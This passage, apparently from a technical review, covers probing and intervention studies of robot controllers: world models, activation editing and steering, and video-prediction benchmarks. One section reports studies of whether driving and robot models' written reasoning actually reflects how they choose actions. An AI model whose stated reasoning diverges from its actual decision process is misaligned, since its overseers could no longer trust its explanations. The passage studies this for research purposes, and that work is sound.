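If the activations contain the surface and the height of the push only as two separate numbers, a linear probe can only add up their effects, so it must predict that raising the push makes the same difference on both surfaces. Its best fit would be −22.5 and 22.5 degrees on the table, and 22.5 and 67.5 on the mat. If a linear probe gets the real pattern right, the network must have combined the height and the surface before the probe read them. A nonlinear probe could combine them itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network had done so.

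Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, made this kind of comparison on a small explicit world model that takes actions as input. Subramanian copied the state of a simulated soft object 3,000 times and executed both the recorded command and a different one. In 41.5 per cent of cases, the images one step later were identical even though the object had moved differently. A tester should therefore choose pushes with visible effects, or the network will seem worse than it is. But even in the 579 cases with the clearest differences, the model's predictions changed by only about 7 per cent of the correct amount in one training run and 15 per cent in another. (These figures are ratios of distances, converted from Subramanian's ratios of squared distances.) Since a network with an action input can depend on it so little, a network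 without one may well do no better.

Training can correct this weakness in an explicit model. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) runs the simulator from the same state with newly sampled actions and trains the model to predict the results. After this training, the model's predictions depend much more strongly on the action. By contrast, a VLA trained to imitate demonstrations usually has data for only one action from each state.

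A failed forced-action test would not be conclusive. The network may never have met such a combination of image and action, and once it has produced an action, it has no obvious use for a prediction of the result. A transition model would be more useful before the choice. The tester can look for one there by using the simulator copies as labels and fitting a separate probe for each push, such as one for the tilt after a push at 3 centimetres and one for the tilt after a push at 11. All of these probes read the same activations, from before any action. Success would fit the definition of an encoded transition model, but the probes would have more opportunity to learn the physics themselves, so the controls become more important:

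| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Labels swapped between whole episodes | Whether the probe memorises examples or follows a slow drift |
| Image embedding, or features from a network without robot training | Whether the image already gives the answer |
| The same network with random weights | Whether arbitrary combinations of the input are enough |
| Elapsed time and the identity of the task | Whether the probe reads how the task usually goes |
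| The action and the joint readings | Whether it reads only the robot's own movement |
| The network as it was before robot training | Whether robot training added the information |

The most demanding comparison tests the activation probe against a single baseline probe that receives elapsed time, the task, the action, the joint readings and the image embedding, using tasks that are new to both probes. Of the six controls, the OpenVLA study included the embedding and a weaker form of label shuffling. Its early version of the network does not replace the random-weights control, because it was already partly trained.

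Some vision-language models can take a similar test in words. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) had them choose the image showing an action's true result from a set that included results of a different action from the same starting state. In one simulator, Qwen2-VL was right for 91.4 per cent of lifts but close to chance for pushes. These models are now old, and a VLA that outputs only movements can't answer such questions.

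### Probes for mass, terrain and maps

Probing for an implicit model began with simpler systems. Othello-GPT, described in *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, but a probe could recover the board state from its activations. In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues reported evidence of maps in the memories of blind navigation agents. Li and colleagues cite this as a case of model-free reinforcement learning producing an internal representation of the world. However, maps and board positions represent state and are not transition models.

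Mass, friction and the shape of the ground are closer to a transition model because they determine what an action will do. A network that encodes the friction coefficient μ encodes one of the two quantities in the cup's tipping limit, d/(2μ), but it may never combine μ with the base width d.

A walking robot without cameras can learn about the ground only from how its body reacts. A 2020 quadruped controller by Joonho Lee and colleagues inferred features of the terrain from a history of such signals. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a newer humanoid controller whose recurrent network keeps a memory from step to step. They fitted ridge probes in some simulated environments and tested them in others. At the last layer before the action, the R² was 0.66 for the slope ahead and 0.54 for a grid of ground heights. It was 0.97 for the previous action, which shows why the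 action is a necessary baseline.

The controller's memory contains information about the terrain partly by design. During training, a separate decoder had to reconstruct the ground and the robot's next state from that memory. Pan and colleagues removed the decoder from the finished controller, but used it to show how the terrain estimate develops. When the robot's foot first hit a stair, the estimated slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate rose above 0.5 within half a second, then moved back towards the true value as the robot took its next steps.

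Another experiment fed the decoder's predicted observations back into the controller for one second of imagined walking. The imagined robot climbed normally if it started in a steady climb, but it became unstable if it started just after the first collision. The decoder had learned to predict only one step ahead. Its forecasts also cover only the controller's own actions, so they cannot show what the controller would expect if it acted differently.

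Researchers probing a recurrent controller could also mistake other regularities in its hidden state for knowledge of the ground. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that cyclic patterns consistently appear in the hidden states of fully trained recurrent policies, so probing experiments on a walking robot should control for the phase of the stride. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that the hidden state tracks how future reward would change with the state of the environment. Since that relationship usually depends on the terrain, a probe might recover the terrain from a network that represents only the terrain's consequences for reward.

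*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) examines a manipulation controller that revises an internal "belief" after each attempt. Probes recover a bar's centre of mass from this belief, both in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, the probe used beliefs from the successful attempt. A robot that succeeds in lifting a bar has probably gripped it near the centre of mass, so the probe might be detecting where the robot gripped rather than a property of the bar. A cleaner design compares episodes that have the same start and actions and differ only in one hidden parameter, as *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) does for explicit world models.

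Engineers don't need a probe if they train the controller to output the physical quantity itself. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) adds explicit estimates of payload and centre of mass to a walking controller's learned features. In simulation, the robot crossed a beam in 96.5 per cent of attempts with these estimates and 97.8 per cent with the true values, averaged over 49 combinations of beam width and payload. An inspector can check such estimates with a scale.

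The evidence for VLAs is weaker. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) probed seven of them for 12 properties of everyday objects. Given the activations for the names of two objects it had not seen in training, a probe identified the heavier one about 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It was better at identifying the more expensive object (80 per cent) and the one more associated with sound (81 per cent). GPT-4.1 labelled the objects by name, so the probes may have picked up what words suggest about weight rather than anything about lifting.

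Robot training did not clearly improve the probes' accuracy. Probes for mass were 8 percentage points less accurate on the VLAs than on the vision-language models they started from when Xu used the activations for the object's name, and 8 points more accurate when Xu used those for the camera image. Xu also made familiar containers heavier in simulation, in one case filling a mug with coffee to raise its mass from 16.5 to 186.1 grams, and indicated the change in the image or the instruction. Most of the VLAs lifted the heavier containers much as they had lifted the original ones, and succeeded less often.

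## Whether the controller acts on what it predicts

The probes on OpenVLA found that its activations contain information about upcoming changes. *VLA-Trace* (2026) notes, however, that studies of this kind do not show whether a network uses what it encodes to produce an action. To find out, an investigator has to change the prediction and see whether the arm moves differently.

### What counts as using a prediction

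The controller's action is a function a = f(o, g, ŷ) of the observation o, the goal g and the prediction ŷ. The controller *uses* the prediction if replacing ŷ with a different prediction ŷ′, with o and g fixed, changes the action in the way ŷ′ warrants. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) similarly considers a prediction valuable if it changes what the system chooses to do next, whether the prediction is a video or a single risk score.

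Suppose the arm is about to push the cup at a height of 9 centimetres and predicts that the cup will not tilt. An investigator changes the predicted tilt from 0 to 90 degrees. If the goal is to keep the cup upright, an arm that uses the prediction should now push lower. If it pushes higher, at 10 centimetres, or starts to shake, the edit has affected the action, but probably only by disturbing the network.

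Which action the new prediction warrants depends on the goal. If the goal is for the cup to lie on its side, a predicted fall is a reason to keep the high push. Making the same edit under both goals can therefore separate a prediction from a plain motor command:

| What the edited activations encode | Goal: cup standing | Goal: cup on its side |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted fall | Arm pushes lower | Arm keeps the high push |
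| A command to push lower | Arm pushes lower | Arm pushes lower |

Learning to predict can also help a controller that never uses a prediction in this sense. A network that has to predict future images may learn to represent motion and contact better, and its actions may benefit even after engineers remove the part that predicts. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Dynamics Models*, isolated this benefit with controllers whose actions cannot depend on the predicted future. They trained four versions of a VLA-based controller and four of a video-based one, then ran each on five real tasks, with 20 attempts per task. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

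| Training | VLA-based | Video-based |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 83 | 66 |
| Future predicted from image and instruction | 87 | 72 |
| Future also predicted from the action module's activations | 89 | 78 |
| The same, with prediction errors also adjusting the action module | 96 | 83 |

The total gains of 13 and 17 percentage points are fairly convincing, but the gains from individual steps are less so, because with 100 attempts per version the standard error of a difference is about 4 to 6 points.

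### How a WAM connects predictions and actions

In a WAM, the wiring determines whether the action could depend on the predicted future at all. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, distinguish six patterns, but an auditor can start with four:

| Wiring | Example | What an auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction feeds action | mimic-video | The action may depend on the predicted future, and editing that future can show how |
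| Action feeds prediction | Forward Dynamics Models | The action cannot depend on the predicted future |
| Joint | DreamZero | Each may depend on the other, so the wiring alone settles nothing |
| Prediction dropped at run time | Fast-WAM | The robot generates no future that its action could depend on |

The other two patterns, bidirectional and interleaved, also pass information both ways, so an auditor can treat them like the joint case. Dropping the prediction has become common because generating video is slow. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several recent WAMs that drop it.

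When the action is an input to the prediction, the prediction comes closest to a transition model because it accounts for the intended movement. But it doesn't affect that movement. It could if engineers added a component that rejects actions with bad predicted outcomes, which would make the system a simple planner.

When the prediction feeds the action, the system first generates a video and then finds an action to match it. The video shows what should happen next, whereas a planner's prediction shows the expected result of a particular push. If an investigator replaces the video with one of the cup falling, the system should respond with a push that tips the cup. A planner with the same prediction would avoid that push. Both kinds of controller would change their actions after the edit, so the auditor needs to know whether the controller treats the predicted future as a target or as a warning.

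### Leaving out the prediction

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, asked whether WAMs need to generate a future when the robot runs. They built four versions of a controller with 6 billion weights, all based on the same pretrained video generator. Fast-WAM learns to predict future frames and actions from the current image, but its action module has no access to the future frames, even in training. At run time it processes the current image once and generates only actions. A joint version generates video and actions together, and a video-first version generates the video before the actions. The fourth version is Fast-WAM without the video training. Their average success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, in per cent, were:

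| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM without video training | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Skipping the prediction made little difference to Fast-WAM's scores, but removing the video training lowered them by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Without video training, it folded a real towel in only 10 per cent of attempts. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, compared with 810 for the version that predicts video first.

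These results show that a controller can do such tasks without generating a future. They don't show that the joint and video-first versions don't use the futures they generate, because each version learned its own way of doing the tasks. The versions also differed far more on some individual tasks than on average. In RoboTwin's unaltered scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62 per cent of attempts and the joint version in 3 per cent, but the joint version was better at placing a stapler on a pad (85 per cent against 77). Generating a future may have caused some of these differences, but separate training runs can also produce different results by chance.

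Fast-WAM's activations might still contain predictions that its actions depend on. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing Fast-WAM with an otherwise identical network trained only on actions. Linear probes predicted the coming change in the scene better from Fast-WAM's activations than from the other network's, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues then subtracted the part of the change that the robot's true action and joint readings could explain, a control that the OpenVLA study lacked.

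The experimenters then took the activations available to the action module and erased the directions that encoded the remaining information, four layers at a time. This changed the actions about as much as erasing random directions did, and less than starting the controller from different random numbers does. Fast-WAM therefore encodes information about the future that hardly affects its actions.

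Some of that information should not affect the controller's actions. Wang and colleagues found that in deep layers, predicting the future relied on the whole scene, including the background, while choosing actions relied on the gripper and the object. A predicted shadow on the wall, for example, should not change how an arm pushes a cup. But at least part of the unused information seems to have been useful. When Wang and colleagues added a small module that passes information from the video part of the network to the action part, the same erasure in layers 12 to 20 markedly changed the actions. With the module, video training added 15.6 percentage points to the success rate on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, compared with 5.2 without it. The erasure shows that the new controller's actions depend on the information, but not that they change in the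 right direction.

### Corrupting and reversing the predicted future

Fast-WAM did well mostly on tasks like those in its training data. Tang and colleagues also tested two pairs of designs under distribution shift. The designs in each pair differed only in whether the action part of the network had access to the generated future. Those with access did better by 16.14 and 14.93 percentage points on LIBERO-Plus, but worse by 2.33 and 4.00 points on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of familiar two-handed tasks.

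The effect of video training also depended on the test. In a separate comparison on RoboCasa-GR1, a controller trained only on actions beat every version with an added prediction task, contrary to what one would expect from Fast-WAM. But on LIBERO-Plus, training on video generation raised the success rate from 77.96 to 81.22 per cent.

Because the designs in each pair were trained separately, the gap could have arisen during training. Tang and colleagues therefore took the two designs with access and altered the generated future while the controller was running, leaving the current image untouched. One intervention mixed noise into the future, at up to half strength. The other swapped the two time slots that make up the future, so that the later one came first. The strongest versions had these effects:

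| Intervention | Tasks | Change in actions | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Familiar and shifted | Under 1% | Not substantial |
| Reversed time | Familiar | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 points |
| Reversed time | Shifted | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the actions depend on the temporal order of the generated future but are largely unaffected by errors in its exact content. The evidence that order matters is strong, since the network, image and task stayed the same. The evidence about content is weaker because these networks generate video by removing noise, so they may be good at recognising a future through added noise. A more demanding test would replace a clear video of the cup sliding with an equally clear video of the cup falling.

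Reversing the video also doesn't show whether the actions change as they should. A reversed video of a successful push shows the cup moving back from the mark. An arm that follows this video should pull the cup back, and so fail the original task. But if the reversal merely disrupted the arm's control, the arm would fail too, so we can't tell the two cases apart from success rates.

Ma and colleagues found a similar tolerance of noise in their own copy of Fast-WAM's joint version. They added noise to the predicted future once, midway through generation, and compared the resulting actions with those of the demonstrators. Full-strength noise increased the error in the actions by 4.44 per cent on LIBERO and 5.52 per cent on RoboTwin, but by only 0.22 to 1.17 per cent on five real tasks. The network could have removed some of the noise in its remaining steps, so these figures probably understate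 how much the actions depend on the predicted future.

This dependence also varies within a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a joint WAM on five long tasks with a real two-armed robot, in 500 trials, and compared it with a version whose actions had no access to the future. The version without access had a larger share of its failures while searching for or approaching an object, and a smaller share during contact. However, a stage's share of failures can rise without more failures in that stage. If a controller fails ten times while approaching and ten times while grasping, and access to the future prevents five of the approach failures, the share during grasping rises from 50 to 67 per cent although the number of grasping failures is unchanged.

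In a second, more direct experiment, Zhu and colleagues disturbed different parts of the predicted future and measured how often the robot still completed each stage. The robot failed more often at searching and approaching when the middle and distant future was disturbed, and at grasping, placing and handing over when the near future was disturbed. An auditor who edits predictions only while the arm is reaching for the cup could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether the controller acts on its predictions during the push.

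A WAM may also show a future that its actions would not produce. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) followed a WAM through training and used a separate world model to predict the results of its actions. An automatic classifier judged whether each predicted ending showed a completed task. The share of successful endings rose from 18 to 50 per cent in the WAM's own video but stayed between 6 and 13 per cent in the separate model's predictions. Both figures come from generated images, and the separate model could underestimate how often the actions succeed. Even if that model is accurate, the action module might be using the video but producing actions that don't achieve what it shows.

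Conversely, a close match between the predicted video and the actions does not show that the controller uses its prediction. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Is the Future Compatible?* that agreement between a WAM's predicted actions and its predicted changes of state separated successful from failed attempts on many tasks. Low agreement is therefore a promising warning sign at run time, but the two predictions could agree because both depend on the same good estimate of where the cup is.

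### Editing the activations of a VLA

Most VLAs do not generate a future that investigators can edit, so investigators alter their activations instead. The instruction is the clearest example of information that a probe can find but the robot ignores. Grant and colleagues found that a linear probe on late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in every VLA they tested. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, succeeded in 96 per cent of trials on LIBERO's Object section with no instruction at all. Without an instruction on the Goal section, where the scene leaves the task unclear, it succeeded in only 12 per cent. A probe would therefore find the same kind of information whether the robot depended on it or barely used it.

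Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then wrote them into its *action expert*, the module that produces the movements, while the robot faced a different scene. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA. A random change of the same size had no such effect.

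On a real arm, transplanting the recorded activations made π0.5 do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the experimenters moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on air or on whatever block was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a motor program tied to fixed coordinates.

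That conclusion fits the failures of VLAs when objects move slightly, but the transplant is weaker evidence for it. The transplant overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position from which it computes movements. By those layers, any controller would probably have converted "go to the cup" into a particular path, so replaying the activations would reproduce that path even if earlier layers worked with objects and consequences. Without the transplant, the arm went to the displaced object.

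Smaller edits can be more informative. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a long list. An investigator can then rescale one feature and leave the rest alone:

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ,

where zᵢ is the current strength of feature i, dᵢ is its pattern of activations, and α is the scaling factor. Setting α to 0 silences the feature.

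Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used the gripper's path to find key moments in each task, such as a grasp or a release. They then picked features whose strength changed at those moments and silenced them one at a time. The table gives success rates on LIBERO in per cent, with ranges where they edited several layers:

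| Part of the network | No edit | Event features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

In OpenVLA, event features matter more than others. Silencing features that were merely very active, either near events or throughout the task, reduced success by less than 5 points. In π0.5's action expert, silencing such features was as damaging as silencing event features, so the collapse in success is little evidence that the module relies on event features in particular. The module may simply stop working when it loses any strong signal.

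The method can also cause failures itself. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with the autoencoder's approximation, which captured 99.9 per cent of their variance, the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. The scaling formula avoids this problem by keeping whatever the approximation misses, but the result shows that a small disturbance can make a robot fail. A lower success rate is therefore poor evidence that an edit removed a prediction rather than disrupting the controller in some other way.

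A graded change in a movement that still succeeds is better evidence. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher in one task, and another feature added 7.2 centimetres in a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. One of the two features came from a random sample rather than from the ranking. Both features could simply be commands to lift higher, and the experiment gives no evidence that either represents what will happen to the bowl.

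Other researchers *steer* a controller by shifting its activations towards a desired pattern. Bear Häon and colleagues (2025), cited by Grant and colleagues, changed the speed and lift height of two VLAs this way. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make VLAs succeed more often. From 15 attempts at a task, they computed a filter that keeps activation patterns typical of success and suppresses those typical of failure. Applying the filter to the action expert raised average success by over 20 percentage points in simulation and over 40 on real robots. For two of the simulated benchmarks, they used VLAs saved early in training, which fail more often and so have more room to improve.

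Miao and colleagues suggest that the action expert's activations contain more information about the task than the expert uses when it acts. That would be the same kind of gap that Wang and colleagues found in Fast-WAM. But the filter might help for a simpler reason, such as correcting a habit of closing the gripper too early, and the gain in success would not distinguish between the two explanations.

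A failure to steer is equally hard to interpret. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) compared activations for clean and disturbed inputs in three world action models. The two sets of activations, reduced to three dimensions, separated clearly in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but hardly at all in LingBot-VA, and steering worked well only in the first two. LingBot-VA may use the same information in a form that a simple shift in activations cannot change.

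### Whether stated reasons match actions

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act, for example "the cup is tall, so push near the base". This text is much easier to read and edit than activations, but the controller might produce it without acting on it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the controller selects its action, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

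Their strictest definition of faithfulness is interventional, like the definition of use. The reasoning has three stages: a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "keep lane". If an investigator overwrites the decision with "turn right", the vehicle must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original action by another route. Taken literally, this is too strict, because "turn right" doesn't specify a steering angle, and even a competent driver also has to look at the road. It is more reasonable to require that the words determine the manoeuvre and the image supplies details such as the steering angle.

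Foutter and colleagues studied Alpamayo, a family of driving models that generate explanations of their decisions. On 200 examples, they compared a version trained on demonstrations with a later version improved with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a better path even when its explanation was no better or had become worse. This suggests that the driving can improve without the reasoning improving, but they did not test whether changing the explanation would change the path.

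They then trained a driving model to give explanations that were consistent with the scene, with each other and with its actions. It did 4 per cent better on their measure of faithfulness than a model trained to match its actions to its words, and 18 per cent better than one trained only to reduce errors in its path. They point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a controller can compute its action separately and still produce a matching explanation.

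The test with edited images has a similar limit. If software removes a fallen tree from the image, a good driving model should no longer change lanes to avoid it or mention it. But a model that derives its words and its actions from the image separately would also pass. Testing whether the action depends on the words requires editing the words while keeping the image the same.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a study called "Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions", which corrupted the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot VLA, during LIBERO tasks. The actions changed when object names were altered, but not when the order of the steps, the spatial terms or the coherence of the text was. If a robot arm pushing a cup had the same weakness, changing "cup" to "bowl" in its reasoning would affect the push, but changing "near the base" to "near the rim" would not, even though the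 location of the push matters most for whether the cup tips.

Mismatches between words and results can also come from failures in execution. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines its faithfulness gap as the difference between a VLA's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. An arm that tries to push low, as it said it would, but slips and hits the rim therefore has a gap, even though it acted on its reasoning.

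### Assumptions behind an intervention

A defender of the purely behavioural approach of Richens and colleagues could object that interventional tests presuppose a causal model of the controller. Before editing "the predicted tilt", an investigator has to decide which activations represent it and assume that these can change independently of everything else and lie on a path from image to action. If these assumptions are wrong, the interpretation of the result is wrong too. For example, when orikabeli edited a world model to move a block, the encoded position of the arm moved nearly as far, so any change in behaviour after such an edit could have come from the block or the arm. The procedure of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs only the controller's choices.

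The objection applies less to a network's connections than to the meanings assigned to its activations. Engineers know every connection in a neural network, and Fast-WAM's connections guarantee that its actions do not depend on generated frames. An investigator can also run the network twice with the same image and random numbers, changing a single activation the second time to measure its effect. It is uncertain whether that activation represents a predicted fall, a command to push lower or something else. Changing the goal from a standing cup to a fallen one can test this, because the first two interpretations imply different behaviour. None of the edits described above rules out a motor command in this way.

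Negative results are more open to other explanations. If the arm's behaviour doesn't change, the investigator may have edited the wrong activations, or the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept-task combinations they tried, which they attribute to such redundancy. An edit that has no effect is therefore not enough to show that the controller doesn't use the prediction.

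Behavioural tests also rely on assumptions about the controller's goals and competence, and they cannot rule out that it uses a lookup table. Combining them with edits to the controller's encoded predictions would provide a better test. In the ten-push test, an arm that gives the cup a 0.7 chance of staying upright switches from one alternative to the other at k = 7. If an investigator changes the encoded probability to 0.5, the arm should switch at k = 5. If the edit instead acted as a command to push lower, the arm would have no reason to change its switching point.

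## Comparing predicted outcomes with real ones

An arm that acts on its predictions can still knock the cup over if the predictions are wrong. To check an action-conditioned prediction, a tester gives the model the first camera image and a sequence of actions, has the robot carry out the same actions from the same starting point, and compares the predicted future with the real one. If the outcome is partly random, as with a push at 9 centimetres, the tester has to repeat the test and compare the predicted probability of each outcome with how often it occurs.

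Many current world models output video, and a predicted video can be right or wrong in four ways:

| Measure | What a tester would ask about the cup |
|---|---|
| Realistic appearance | Could this pass for a real video of an arm and a cup? |
| Robot motion | Does the arm follow the path that the commands specify? |
| Physical outcome | Does the cup end up where it really did, and standing or fallen as it really was? |
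| Response to a changed action | If the push moves from 3 to 9 centimetres, does the predicted result change as the real one does? |

A model might show the cup sliding to the mark regardless of the height of the push. For low pushes, its videos can look real and show both the right arm movement and the right outcome, so only switching to a high push reveals the error. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes another failure, where the robot in the video does not move as commanded but the scene reacts as if it had. The cup then ends up in the right place although nothing in the video pushed it there. Appearance is the weakest of the four measures. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, point out that a plausible video does not show that a model captures the effects of a robot's actions.

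### Replaying real attempts

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted videos with 335 recordings of real manipulation. In 100 recordings, people operated the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot. In 75 they operated YAM, another two-armed robot, and in 100 they used their own hands. In the remaining 60, the VLA π0.5 controlled the AgiBot. The tasks were moving fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening and closing drawers.

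The recordings of people's actions last about two minutes each and contain several attempts. About 40 per cent of the attempts fail, for example because the gripper closes on nothing or drops the fruit on the way. These failures are essential to the test because a model that always predicted success would look accurate if tested only on successful attempts.

Each model received the first image and the full sequence of recorded actions, but no later images. Three scores, each from 0 to 100, compare its video with the real one:

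- *Physical outcome* is the share of statements about the scene after each attempt, such as "the banana is on the table", that hold in the predicted image.
- *Spatial alignment* measures how far the arm and the objects are from their real positions in the image. A displacement of up to 30 pixels earns full marks and one of 150 pixels earns none, with a deduction if the match is uncertain.
- *Local appearance* compares the images only around the arm and the objects, so a well-drawn background cannot raise the score.

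Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the AgiBot. They first trained these five further on 1,779 AgiBot episodes, in which about 20 per cent of attempts failed. The table gives the scores for the episodes in which people operated the robot. The combined score is the average of the three scores.

| Model | Outcome, full episode | Alignment, full episode | Appearance, full episode | Combined, first 30 seconds | Combined, full episode |
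|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 60.26 | 73.49 | 56.24 | 73.86 | 63.33 |
| IRASim | 42.06 | 37.60 | 25.47 | 49.20 | 35.04 |
| Ctrl-World | 38.31 | 29.44 | 23.45 | 49.59 | 30.40 |
| DreamDojo | 37.97 | 18.10 | 25.18 | 50.56 | 27.08 |
| Cosmos 3 | 33.43 | 25.26 | 21.10 | 53.99 | 26.60 |

GE-Sim 2.0 scored 73.49 for alignment and 60.26 for outcome. Duan and colleagues infer that following the robot's motion and predicting its physical effects are separate problems. They are probably right, but these scores are weak evidence because one depends on a distance in pixels and the other on a list of statements. Comparing alignment scores for the arm and the objects is more convincing because both use the same scale. Over the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the objects, while Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model had such a gap on every robot and on human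 hands. In one clip, the predicted arm moved almost as the real one did, but the drawer that the real arm closed stayed open in the prediction.

The recordings of π0.5 show a similar pattern. GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher than IRASim on alignment (78.70 against 51.62) but not on outcome (57.03 against 62.18, each with a margin of error of about 7 points).

GE-Sim 2.0 may follow actions so well because it receives them as maps that show where in the image the grippers should go. But the models also differ in training data, memory of earlier frames and action format, so the benchmark can't isolate the cause. In the first 30 seconds, GE-Sim 2.0 led the next-best model by 19.9 points on the AgiBot G2 but by only 6.8 on YAM. Duan and colleagues note that it had trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot, which resembles the G2 more than YAM does. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since GE-Sim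 2.0 has 2 billion weights and Cosmos 3 has 16 billion.

### How far to trust the judge

The outcome score relies on GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images. Human annotators mark when each attempt ends. GPT-5.5 writes the statements based on the real image from that moment, then marks each one true or false for the predicted image.

Duan and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.5, on the real images, and it marked every statement true. Human annotators also compared the statements with those images. In a separate study, 119 people chose the better video in 128 pairs of predictions, each time on a given measure. The benchmark's scores agreed with 88.1 to 93.2 per cent of their choices, depending on the measure. This is good evidence that the scores rank models correctly, but it doesn't establish what a score of 60 means.

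Another check suggests that the outcome scores are too high. For 40 changes in a scene, such as a drawer opening, Duan and colleagues replaced the image taken after the change with an earlier one, in which the new statement was false. With a perfect judge, the outcome score should have dropped to zero, but it fell by only 67.9 per cent. The judge, GPT-5.5, therefore seems to have accepted about a third of the false statements. That fits its instructions, which were to mark statements "false" only for clear contradictions.

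Easy statements raise the scores further. If the robot picks up one of three pieces of fruit on the table, a video in which nothing moves can still score 67 points, because the other two pieces are where they should be. A useful baseline would be the score for a video that repeats the first image.

### How errors grow over a long rollout

Cosmos 3's combined score fell from 53.99 over the first 30 seconds to 26.60 over the full episode. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell more slowly, from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over 120. The models generate video in chunks of between 5 and 25 frames on the two robots. Each chunk starts from frames that the model generated itself, so a small error in the cup's position carries into the next prediction.

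Wrong predictions also accumulate. Suppose a model predicts the outcome of each push correctly nine times in ten, and a wrong prediction permanently misplaces the cup in the predicted scene. After ten pushes, the predicted scene is correct only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of the time.

Some models keep several earlier frames as memory, but this does not prevent the decline. Ctrl-World keeps six, compared with four in GE-Sim 2.0, and its combined score still fell from 49.59 to 30.40.

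A short test can also favour a model that does worse over longer periods. On the AgiBot, Cosmos 3 had the second-best combined score for periods of up to 60 seconds, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. The right test length depends on how the model will be used. V-JEPA 2-AC takes a new image after every movement, so its planner depends mainly on short predictions. A developer who wants to test a controller entirely inside a learned simulator needs accuracy over the whole task.

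On human hands, JointControlVideo's outcome score hardly changed, from 55.47 for the first 30 seconds to 56.33 for full episodes, while its appearance score fell from 20.50 to 8.10. Duan and colleagues conclude that such models preserve coarse physical plausibility over long periods. But a lenient judge and easy statements could also keep the outcome score in the fifties as the video's appearance worsens.

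### Predicting success from actions that fail

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, from which a model may learn that tasks end well whatever the robot does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, call this tendency *optimism bias* and define it as

OB = P(video shows success | the action really fails).

They took successful action sequences and altered them in six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, shaking during contact, a tilted wrist, and an arm that overshoots the object. For the weak grip, for instance, they halved the commands to the robot's left hand from 40 per cent of the way through the movement. They tested 12 model configurations. Half received motor commands. The other half received written descriptions, such as an attempt to lift an apple with 0.1 newtons of grip force. The score for failure preservation is 100 × (1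 − OB), so higher is better. These are the results for the models with motor commands and for two of the others:

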